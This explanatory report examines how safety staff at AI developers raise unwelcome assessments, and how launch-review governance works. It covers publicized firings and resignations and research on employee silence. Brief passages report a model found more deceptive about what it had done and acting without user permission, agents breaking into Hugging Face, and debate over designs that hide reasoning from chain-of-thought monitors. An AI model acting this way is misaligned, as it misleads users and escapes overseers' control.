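# How safety staff at AI developers raise unwelcome assessments, and whether they can do so safely

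## Safety staff, their assessments and the people who decide

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ people to judge how dangerous those models are and how well their safeguards work. These *internal safety staff* test models, build safeguards, or review whether a model is safe to train, use or release. Their findings go into a *launch review*, where the company weighs the safety evidence before releasing a model or using it internally. An *unwelcome assessment* is a judgement that would delay or change a plan, or that finds fault with the company's own safety work. Whether it has any effect depends on who makes it, whom they tell, and what they risk by speaking up.

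### What safety staff produce

Much of the work is testing. A capability test measures what a model can do without its protections, such as whether it could help someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. A safeguard test measures how well the protections work. Staff or contractors known as red-teamers act as attackers and try to get help that the protections are meant to block.

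OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Staff run automated capability tests on every covered model before deployment and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. A model that reaches a danger threshold also requires a Safeguards Report, which matches each route to severe harm with the safeguards against it, gives the evidence that they work, estimates the remaining risk and lists notable limitations of the information. An evaluator who doubts a test would want that doubt listed among the limitations. Many launches may involve little new safeguard testing, since OpenAI expects most of them to need few new safeguards and little stress-testing beyond that done for earlier launches.

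Developers publish a system card with a new model, describing its tests and their results. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI also writes a model report to satisfy Californian and European law. Anthropic also issues a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to set out in this report the risk that remains from each threat after its precautions, and to explain whether the benefits justify that risk.

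Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "early warning evaluations" to estimate how close a model is to a capability level that could lead to severe harm. If a model reaches such a level, the company assesses the remaining risk with the help of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable.

OpenAI calls for "holistic judgment" on whether a model has crossed a threshold, and Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". Two competent evaluators can disagree about the same results, so it matters a good deal which of them gives an assessment.

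### Who receives the assessments

At OpenAI both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders from different departments. The group can recommend deployment, ask for further evaluation of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or different conditions of release. It only advises, and the chief executive or a designee makes the decision. The decision-maker may accept whatever risk remains and can decide without the group's participation. The same leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and also appoints its chair.

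The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the executives. It can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described the committee as more powerful, saying it can itself hold back a release while safety concerns remain open. The arrangement may soon change, as Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, a month after its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

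At Anthropic, subject experts draft the Risk Report and ask colleagues to comment, specifically on weak methods and gaps in the analysis. The draft and comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the models as a result. They then send the decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of the board's members. This helps critics somewhat, because the board can read an objection that the chief executive rejected, though normally only after the decision. The board and the trust must also give approval only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose much of the risk.

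Google discloses less. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that approves model releases, but does not identify its members. A separate council of senior managers and Alphabet board members advises on the long-term risks and benefits of artificial general intelligence, a much broader subject than whether to release a particular model. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the framework's new governance section "thin".

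Developers' safety frameworks are often vague about who decides. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve developers against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They found it unclear who had the final decision or a veto over significant steps such as pausing development. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and only Anthropic described a similar post in detail. The scores cover written commitments, which may be better or worse than actual practice, and Anthropic and Google have since revised their frameworks.

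### An evaluator two days before a launch

The following case is invented, and later sections return to it. An evaluator works on safeguards at a developer that plans to release a model on Thursday. On Tuesday morning she reads the draft report on a filter that should block help with biological weapons. Six red-teamers spent forty hours trying to get past it and failed, and the draft calls the filter robust. She notices that they sent only single requests, all in English. Outsiders who got past the filter on the previous model had spread their request over a dozen turns of conversation.

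Her manager designed the test, and to save time he reused the plan from the last launch. The head of safety has already told the executives that testing went well. Two colleagues have read the same draft without comment. The launch review meets on Wednesday afternoon, and a better test would take about a week.

She claims that this test could not have shown whether the filter fails, though she has no evidence that it does. That is harder to say in a meeting than "I broke it". Under OpenAI's rules, the Safety Advisory Group could respond appropriately by requesting further evaluation of the safeguard, but only if it hears about her doubt.

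### Objecting to a launch and criticising the safety work

Some unwelcome assessments are *launch objections*, meaning judgments that a model or plan is not safe enough. A launch objection costs the company money, because a delay postpones revenue and extra protection can be expensive to run. Constantin put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. The objection mostly threatens people outside the safety team, namely the product managers who have to meet a launch date and the executives who promised it. Safety leaders may welcome the objection, because the company employs them to find such problems.

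Safety staff may also conclude that the company's safety work is weaker than the company says. *Criticism of the safety work* may cost the company nothing at first, and it can arise when no launch is pending. But it threatens the people who designed the tests, signed the reports and told the board that all was well, and these are the people who would ordinarily pass bad news upward. Anthropic has addressed part of this problem. Its Responsible Scaling Officer receives reports that the company is breaking its policy, but reports about the officer's own conduct must also go to a member of the board.

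In a recent example of a launch objection, OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes Maxwell Zeff's report in the *Wall Street Journal* that researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. Sam Altman, the chief executive, treated the decision as ordinary business, reasoning that the model would not have been good for users.

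So an objection to a launch can succeed, at least when the safety leaders share it and the product would have disappointed customers anyway. The episode is much weaker evidence about how the same company would treat a tester who said the tests themselves were poor.

The hypothetical evaluator has to ask for a week's delay and say that the reason is her manager's inadequate test. Her manager then has to admit to a shortcut at the review, whereas he could have presented the discovery of a flaw in the filter as a success for his team.

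### How criticism travels, and what stops it

She can take her doubt to her manager, who has a say in her pay and her next assignment. She can mention it to one of the two colleagues who read the draft. They have no authority over her, but she needs their cooperation and may one day need their good opinion. Or the safety team can raise it with the executives, in which case the head of safety will probably present it.

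A single doubt often passes through all of these steps, and it can be weakened at each. For example, a colleague agrees that the testing was "a bit narrow". The manager adds a line about limited coverage to the limitations section. The head of safety, who has ten minutes with the executives, reports that the filter held up in testing and that the team will extend the tests after release. Nobody has lied, but the people deciding have not heard that the test could not support its conclusion.

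Researchers who study such situations use *voice* to mean telling people with the power to act about a problem, doubt or proposal at work. If the evaluator complains only to a friend in another department, that is not voice, however frank she is. *Self-censorship* is withholding a relevant view for fear of the consequences or because sharing it seems pointless. The evaluator would be censoring herself if she kept quiet because she feared her manager or because she was sure the Thursday date would not change.

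*Conformity* is moving one's stated judgement, or one's real one, towards that of the group. Suppose one of her colleagues had the same doubt on Monday, saw that nobody else objected, and by Tuesday honestly believes that forty hours is plenty. A promise of protection would not lead him to raise the doubt, because he no longer has it, but it might well help someone who is keeping a doubt to herself. An outsider who sees only that two people signed the same draft cannot tell whether they kept quiet about a doubt or stopped having it.

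*Psychological safety* is a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting error or disagreeing, without being punished. That belief can be wrong. *Retaliation* is any harm that people do to someone for raising a concern, from dismissal to worse assignments or exclusion from meetings. The smaller harms are harder to prove, because a manager who takes an evaluator off the next launch may be punishing her or may simply need her elsewhere.

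People also tend to confuse anonymity with confidentiality. A report is *anonymous* when nobody can tell who made it, and *confidential* when someone knows but promises not to tell. A confidential report lets the recipient ask follow-up questions, but the reporter has to trust the recipient. Anonymity doesn't require that trust, but it is easily lost in a small team. Perhaps only four people know that the red-teamers sent only single requests in English. An unsigned note that mentions this narrows the possible writers to those four, and the writer's manager knows which of them had asked about it.

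### What is particular to these employers

Speaking up carries risks in any workplace. The stakes at AI developers are unusual in a few ways, some of which encourage staff to speak up while others discourage it.

Staff receive much of their pay in company shares, which they usually earn in instalments over several years. An employee who leaves or is dismissed before then can lose the remaining instalments. The shares also tie her wealth to any launch she wants to delay.

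The field is also small. A safety researcher who leaves one developer may well apply to another, or to an organisation that tests models for developers, and someone there is likely to know her former manager. It is hard to establish how often critics get a bad informal reference, since such conversations leave little record. Fear of a bad reference could keep people quiet even if such references were rare.

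Secrecy makes it harder for the evaluator to check her own judgement. She mostly cannot ask a friend at another firm to look over her work, as an engineer with doubts about a bridge could, because the test plan, the filter and the model are confidential. When OpenAI (2026) published its policy on raising concerns, it prohibited retaliation but kept its ban on revealing trade secrets, with an exception for disclosures that the law protects.

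Launches also come in quick succession. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that it could develop and deploy better models "more often than ever", and by Mowshowitz's count, less than a month had passed since GPT-6 Astra when the company cancelled that model's successor. At that pace, a week's delay takes up a large share of the time between models, and everyone has a respectable reason to put off a doubt until the next model.

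However, skilled staff are scarce, which gives them bargaining power. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that competition for the most sought-after researchers has driven individual pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars, and that some of these researchers publicly clash with company strategy. Employees told her that they had helped push OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. She also reports a limit to employees' power: OpenAI dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

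The evaluator may have little of this power. Curi attributes it to a small elite whom the companies need to build better models. Losing one of them could set a company back, while losing someone who tests filters might not delay anything before Thursday.

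## What has happened to safety staff who spoke up

An evaluator deciding whether to question her manager's test will probably think of people who spoke up before her. The publicly known cases come almost entirely from OpenAI and Anthropic, and most ended with someone leaving. The harm to the people who spoke up is often fairly clear, but it is harder to tell whether they changed anything, because executives rarely credit a critic and often had other reasons to act.

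### OpenAI in 2024

In April 2024 OpenAI reportedly dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for leaking information. Aschenbrenner belonged to the superalignment team, which studied how people could keep control of AI systems much more capable than themselves. According to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, the dismissals followed an internal investigation, but it was unclear what the two had allegedly leaked.

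Aschenbrenner gave a different account in a podcast interview, which Mowshowitz summarised in *OpenAI #8*. He said he had refused to sign a staff letter demanding that the board resign after it tried to remove Altman, and had written a memo about what he saw as the company's terrible cybersecurity. Mowshowitz warned that this was only one side of the story, though OpenAI had not responded more than a week later. In 2026, Mowshowitz found it credible that the leak was a pretext and that Aschenbrenner lost his job for taking his security concerns to the board.

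Other employees shared those concerns. UA.News' *Працівники OpenAI роками попереджали про прогалини в безпеці*, a Ukrainian summary of an NDTV report, cites five people who said staff had warned OpenAI's management and board about weak internal security before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Employees with access to the code could reportedly see technical details of many projects they did not work on. OpenAI says it keeps its most sensitive work in separate, restricted repositories. One of the sources said a senior product executive moved a quarter of the product engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026. If that is right, the company acted on the problem, but only after the Hugging Face attack and nearly four years after the first warnings.

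Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's superalignment team, both resigned in May 2024. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, but Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also said he had disagreed with the leadership about priorities for quite some time, so he had objected internally, as a senior manager, before he resigned.

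Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly responded to Leike's protest by saying it was fine if the company's safety bar delayed releases, as Axios reported in *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). By then OpenAI had disbanded Leike's team and was spreading its work across the company.

*Transformer* counted eight safety-minded people who had recently left OpenAI. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had given up equity so that he could criticise the company later. *Transformer* also cited a *Washington Post* report that the investigation preceding Altman's return to the board gave employees no confidential way to share what they knew.

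### Resignations in 2026

In February 2026 two more researchers resigned publicly within about a week of each other. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote that it had become difficult to ensure that principles really guided actions. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its reported plans for advertising in ChatGPT. According to Scripps News, she argued that people had confided medical fears and relationship troubles to the chatbot, and that advertising would give the company a reason to manipulate them. Neither case closely resembles a dispute over a test, since Hitzig objected to a business decision and Sharma's concern was quite general.

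Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September drew far more attention. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, and said both cared more about beating their rivals than about safety, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. He told Axios that he had left two months before any of his equity would have vested (*Scoop*, 2026). He chose to take this financial loss, and he cited it as evidence that he no longer gained anything from Anthropic's valuation.

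His colleagues supported him, first in private and then under their own names. "It's what we've all been saying," one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat, according to a *New York Times* report reprinted in *The Irish Times*. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, publicly put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that AI companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone.

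Four days after Coxon's announcement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development. Altman agreed, and said that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. Coxon may well have hastened these statements, but his effect can't be separated from that of staff at several companies, who had been organising since the Hugging Face attack in July. Six people told the *New York Times* that workers were pressing executives directly for a pause.

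David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI in October is more directly relevant to the evaluator. Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with each major launch, and he concluded that the company was not taking enough care. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, which Mint quotes at length, he blamed a culture of "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". He wanted AI companies to rely more on safety expertise from other fields. He also wanted new science to ensure that much more capable models make safe choices when nobody is watching, and he wanted it before anyone builds them.

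He was criticizing safety work that he had himself described to the public. OpenAI answered that it was expanding its real-time monitoring and its work with external evaluators, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. None of this directly addresses his complaint about the pace of launches, though the willingness to pause comes close.

Sharma, Hitzig, Coxon and Robinson all left by choice. Their departures are good evidence of how strongly they disagreed, but poor evidence of how their employers would have treated them if they had stayed and kept objecting.

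### The dismissal of Wang, Korbak and Balesni

OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, though the two sides disagree about why. The fullest account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* reconstruction reprinted in the *Hindustan Times*.

Much of the dispute grew out of work on a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. Safety staff read this text for signs that a model is misbehaving. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak co-led a paper arguing that developers should preserve the ability to monitor models this way. Wang was a co-author. By the summer of 2026, staff at several companies were discussing new model designs that would reason for longer and write down less of their reasoning.

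Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel whose members included OpenAI's chief scientist. In August, Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar proposal. He says that he discussed this second proposal with a board member and a senior executive, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it with Greenblatt, whom OpenAI had authorised him to talk to.

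Korbak was the technical contact for Redwood and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, in their outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep the investigators from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak argued internally that METR would not get enough access. He communicated with Greenblatt, whom METR had hired to help read the logs, on OpenAI's internal Slack and on the encrypted messaging app Signal.

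Wang coined the term "pacing" for slowing the most advanced AI development until safety work catches up, and she had signed a petition for it in July. All three researchers also criticised the industry in public while they worked at OpenAI. On 11 September Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did, but very happy to be allowed to say so.

On 1 September the news site The Information had published a story about the design of OpenAI's latest model. Within weeks OpenAI opened a leak investigation. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had turned on disappearing messages for their chats with Greenblatt. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

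OpenAI announced the dismissals on 1 October without naming anyone. Its statement accused the three employees of mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, 2026). The company also told CBS News that it had uncovered a pattern of misconduct (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

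The three replied on 8 October with an open letter to OpenAI's board members and safety bodies. They denied being the source for The Information's story and wrote that they had followed the company's working norms as these stood at the time. They made three recommendations:

- OpenAI should keep its public commitment to place outside safety auditors inside the company, and should not use the dismissals as a pretext for dropping it.
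- It should preserve the ability to monitor its most advanced models.
- It should continue to support open dialogue between its safety researchers and those elsewhere.

They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

Balesni wrote that OpenAI explained his firing by telling him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that OpenAI was hinting he had leaked intellectual property. Korbak wrote that he had heard only that the problem was how he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing. Both statements appear in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report.

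Wang's case concerned an executive's email. According to Financial Express, she said OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting work. She said she asked IT to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but nobody did, and her phone showed the executive's messages alongside her own. By her account, she opened a sensitive email by mistake, told the executive immediately and asked IT again to remove her access.

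OpenAI's research leaders wrote on 9 October that the investigation had found a significant breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter", and that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". They promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith, and they agreed with the three about monitoring and outside assessors. They did not describe the further breach, saying the company generally keeps individual employment matters private.

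### What outsiders can establish

The two sides agree that the company examined the phones, that Korbak and Balesni were in contact with Greenblatt, and that Wang had access to an inbox she no longer needed. Neither disputes that the three had criticised OpenAI openly for weeks without losing their jobs over it, or that their work involved outside safety researchers.

OpenAI and the researchers disagree about whether any confidential information reached an outsider. All three researchers say they never shared any, and Greenblatt denies giving any to *The Information*. The two sides also disagree about whether the researchers had permission for what they did. OpenAI's spokeswoman told the *Journal* that the company had not approved Signal for such work, but that using it was not the only reason for the firings. Korbak called disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley.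 The spokeswoman also said that OpenAI had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox itself, so the objection must concern something she did with it, which the company has not specified.

Some of the conversations in which Korbak allegedly committed misconduct were also part of his safety work. An employee who helps outside investigators has to share information with them, and a company with valuable secrets has a real interest in what the employee shares. If Korbak told METR too much, OpenAI could have dismissed him for that regardless of his opinions. If he told METR nothing improper, the complaint about how he communicated would be hard to distinguish from a complaint that he pressed for more access.

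An employer can find a genuine breach and still punish it more harshly because the person is a nuisance. Finding out whether OpenAI did this probably requires evidence that only the company holds, and some of it may no longer exist because messages have disappeared. It would help to know how OpenAI treated employees who had used Signal or opened the wrong email but had never criticised the company.

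Mowshowitz reported that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, which he attributed to OpenAI's record. He also acknowledged that the company might have legal and ethical reasons for withholding its evidence. Aschenbrenner said OpenAI had told him exactly which action he lost his job for, and Mowshowitz thought this made the company look worse. An employer may therefore prefer to be vague about its reasons, whether they are good or bad.

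### Lawmakers' questions and new rules for outsiders

On the day of the announcement, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said, "Looks like they're firing whistleblowers" (Common Dreams, *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*). On 29 October, he and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman to ask what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a fireable offence. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and asked Altman to promise not to fire employees for sharing safety information. The letter, described in Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026), set a deadline of 13 November for answers.

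The lawmakers also raised an earlier episode, reported by the *New York Times*, that is closer to the evaluator's situation than any of the dismissals. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. On the day the lawmakers wrote, OpenAI announced that its new monitors had flagged the attack more than 30 hours ahead in a replay.

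A replay is an easier test than a live attack, because the engineers who built the monitors already knew what had happened. The result still gives some idea of how useful the warning might have been. In this case the warning reached executives, who put the schedule first. It is not publicly known whether the two employees faced any consequences for giving it.

Casar and his colleagues could not compel OpenAI to reply in October. Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, note that Democrats gain subpoena power when they take control of Congress on 3 January 2027. Lawmakers could then demand the investigation file, although they might not publish it. The three researchers are not publicly known to have sued. On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Pentagon Hand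 Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI called the suit unfair, and nothing links it to the dismissals.

Both companies have since announced terms for outside evaluators. In October Anthropic agreed to give METR staff what it called "employee-like access". It told employees that they should share information with METR, except in certain categories such as model architectures, which gives them a usable rule for what they may discuss.

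OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, so it did not use the dismissals as a reason to abandon outside assessment altogether. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* gives some of the terms for one of them, Apollo Research. Apollo may speak to OpenAI's researchers, but it can publish what they tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

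Suppose the evaluator tells an Apollo researcher that the red-teamers tried only single requests in English. Apollo could publish this if it found the same thing in the test logs, and finding it there would also make the information harder to trace to her. If she tells Apollo that her manager dismissed her doubt in conversation, there may be no log, and publication would depend on OpenAI. Mowshowitz considers the agreements useful but weaker than Altman's September pledge, and he reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable. The three had asked for rules on what an employee may say, to whom and on which app, and limits on what an assessor may publish don't provide those.

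### Critics who kept their jobs

Many people have criticised AI developers in public without any reported punishment. Hubinger is the clearest example. He made his remark about human extinction in September, and in late November *Scoop — AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) quoted another of his warnings and referred to him as Anthropic's alignment lead. The September reports about Steele and Kirsch mention no reprisals, but it was then too early to judge the effect on their careers.

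Signing in large numbers also gave people some protection. In their October letter, the dismissed researchers claimed that nearly 400 OpenAI employees had signed the July petition for a slower pace, according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*. Wang counted 1,386 signatories across the industry and guessed that they made up 8 to 10% of the staff at the leading developers. Even if the OpenAI figure is somewhat too high, hundreds of people apparently thought it safe to sign. OpenAI almost certainly had no general policy of dismissing signatories, though it might still treat someone as prominent as Wang differently from a less prominent signatory.

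The petition asked the US government to slow the whole industry down. An employee could sign it without criticizing her own team's work, and within two months her chief executive had endorsed the general idea. The evaluator's objection is much narrower and would embarrass an identifiable person, and she would probably make it alone.

Staff have also won some changes in company policy. After some researchers publicly attacked a political group that promotes AI, Brockman cancelled a further $25 million donation to it, Curi reported. OpenAI later backed an Illinois transparency bill and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. Employees take part of the credit for this shift. A spokesperson acknowledged plenty of internal debate but said the technology and the pace of advances in its capabilities ultimately drove OpenAI's positions.

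Both explanations can be partly true. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives had to embrace regulation to retain top researchers, which supports the employees' version. Others close to the companies said that the political backlash against AI and the safety incidents had made some regulation seem inevitable, and that executives wanted to influence its terms. The donation is the most convincing case for the employees' version, because the researchers had attacked the group it was meant for and Brockman then cancelled it.

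All these changes concern lobbying and legislation. The best-known success on a technical question remains the cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and in that case the head of safety systems shared the researchers' concerns. There is little public evidence of a junior employee persuading a developer to redo a test over her manager's objection. This may seldom happen, or companies may have no reason to announce it when it does.

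### Staff who think executives are out of touch

In November Mills reported on debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic about unreleased models. More than two dozen sources familiar with the debates told her that many employees no longer believed anyone could release the models safely. Some thought researchers would find a fix, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Several employees of leading developers said that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

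Mills's sources were anonymous, she did not say how many made the complaint about executives, and people who talk to reporters are likely to be more worried than their colleagues. Still, two dozen sources are too many to dismiss as a few malcontents. The complaint could mean that staff told executives how bad they think the risks are, and the executives disagreed. Or the warnings may have been weakened before they reached executives, as the evaluator's doubt would be if her manager turned it into a line about limited coverage. Better channels for raising concerns would help only in the second case.

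OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company might hold back "even when it costs us" and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. These answers are more substantial than a general promise to listen, because a delay costs money and outsiders can sometimes check whether it happened.

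### How far the visible cases can be trusted

Dismissals and public resignations make news, but unspoken doubts and problems that managers quietly fix usually do not. Suppose forty people at one developer raise serious doubts in a year. Their managers act on thirty of the doubts, talk nine people out of theirs and fire one person. At another developer, nobody says anything. The first developer is plainly the better place to raise a doubt, yet newspapers would report one dismissal there and none at the second.

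The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a group that supports insiders at AI companies, has reportedly gathered six named cases and sixteen anonymous reports. These people chose to come forward, and no one knows how many employees raised concerns over the same period, so the collection cannot yield a rate of retaliation or a ranking of companies. Readers also cannot easily compare an anonymous report with the employer's version. The cases are more useful as descriptions of what can go wrong.

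A dismissal can also silence other people, whatever the real reason for it. Korbak told the *Journal* that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns, though his evidence is second-hand and he has an obvious interest in saying so. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes Wang's warning that "you could be next, without being told why". That would worry a cautious employee even if OpenAI's account were entirely true. Employees who know only that the case involved outside researchers, a messaging app and an email have to guess what to avoid, and the safest choice is to have as little to do with outsiders as possible.

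If the evaluator worked at OpenAI, she might have wanted to message an acquaintance at METR to ask, in general terms, whether forty hours of testing with single requests is enough to call a filter robust. After 1 October she would probably not send the message. She would then have only her colleagues' opinions to help her judge the test, and two of them have already read the draft and said nothing.

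## Why staff stay silent or go along with the group

The silence of the two colleagues who read the draft could have several causes, each needing a different remedy. They may have been afraid to object, or thought it pointless. They may have noticed that nobody else was worried and concluded that the test was fine. Or they may not have known the one fact that would have made the test look weak.

### Fear and futility

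Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees about concerns they had kept from their bosses. The interviewees were part-time MBA students at a large urban university who worked in industries such as finance, consulting and advertising. Thirty-four (85%) had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they considered important. About half still said they were generally comfortable speaking up. Some could talk to their boss about a particular project but not about a wider problem in the organisation.

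The subject they most often said they avoided was the performance or competence of a colleague or boss, which 37.5% named. The evaluator's doubt about her manager's test belongs in this category, even though she would present it as a technical point.

The interviewees often gave more than one reason for their silence:

| Reason | Share of the 40 |
|---|---|
| Others would see them as a troublemaker or complainer | 30% |
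| They would damage relationships they relied on | 27.5% |
| Nothing would change | 25% |
| Someone would punish them, for example by blocking a promotion | 22.5% |
| They would hurt or embarrass somebody else | 20% |

In a sample this small, 25% and 22.5% differ by one person, so the order of the reasons means little. Fear of a bad reputation or a spoiled relationship came up at least as often as fear of formal punishment, which is mostly what a rule against retaliation addresses.

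Milliken and her co-authors offer what they call a speculative theory of why people worry so much about labels such as "troublemaker". Once someone has the label, colleagues start to interpret everything she does in light of it, so an ordinary question in a meeting sounds like an attack. They trust her less and leave her out of discussions. She then has trouble getting the information and help she needs, so her work gets worse and her career suffers, even if nobody decides to punish her.

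The researchers compare the decision to stay silent to a calculation of expected costs and benefits. A simple version is that the evaluator speaks if

*q × B > p × C + e*

where *q* is the chance that speaking changes anything, *B* is how much she values the change, *p* is the chance that she suffers for it, *C* is how bad that would be, and *e* is the time and awkwardness of raising the matter at all. Suppose *B* is 100, *C* is 40 and *e* is 2, in whatever units she likes. If she sees a 5% chance of success and a 10% chance of suffering for it, she compares 5 with 6 and keeps quiet. If the company halves the danger, she compares 5 with 4 and speaks. But if she sees only a 1% chance of success, she keeps quiet even when speaking is perfectly safe, because 1 is less than 2.

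Protecting staff from punishment addresses fear but not *futility*, the belief that nothing will change. Promising an evaluator that nobody will punish her does little good if she has seen three earlier objections ignored. She needs evidence that objections sometimes succeed. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up* describes related work by Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan, who ran a laboratory experiment and two surveys and found that a sense of powerlessness is a key reason employees stay silent.

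People don't calculate this neatly. A frightened person more easily remembers things that confirm her fear, so she may overestimate *p*. She also learns from what happens to others. Of the 34 people who had stayed silent, 26 believed that co-workers knew about the same problem and were also uneasy about raising it. Several had never suffered for speaking up but had seen a manager berate someone else. The OpenAI dismissals may have raised other employees' estimates of *p* in the same way.

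### Unspoken rules about the boss

People also stay silent without deliberating, because speaking up would feel improper. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) studied taken-for-granted beliefs about when speaking up at work is risky or inappropriate. They interviewed people at a large corporation, used a survey to check whether the beliefs were common elsewhere, and developed survey measures for five of them in two further studies. The beliefs were widely held and helped explain silence even after accounting for other known factors.

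The five beliefs, going by the summaries in Agility Visual's *Speaking upward is referred to as “voice”* and Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, are roughly these:

- Whoever created a process will take offence if someone suggests changing it.
- You need solid data or a solution before you raise a problem.
- Don't raise problems with your boss in front of people who rank above him.
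- Don't embarrass your boss in front of the group by speaking up without warning him.
- If you want to advance, be careful about pointing out improvements to your boss.

The evaluator would break nearly all of these rules by speaking up at Wednesday's launch review. Her manager designed the test. She has no evidence that the filter fails, and the only solution she can offer is a week's delay. Executives will be in the room, and if she first notices the problem during the meeting, she will have had no chance to warn her manager.

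Ragan quotes Detert and Edmondson as writing that people sometimes experience their reluctance to speak up as "a sense of inappropriateness" rather than intense fear. A survey that asks whether staff fear retaliation could therefore miss this reluctance, since an employee might truthfully answer no and still never contradict her manager in a meeting.

Such rules are sometimes sensible. Managers tend to react more defensively to criticism in front of others than to the same criticism in private, especially from someone they don't know well. Asking for data also spares a team many vague worries. But the rule about data is especially harmful in safety testing, where the complaint may be that nobody has collected the data. A manager can loosen this rule by telling staff in advance that "this test could not have found the problem" is a sufficient objection, even without proof that the problem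 exists.

### Going along with a unanimous group

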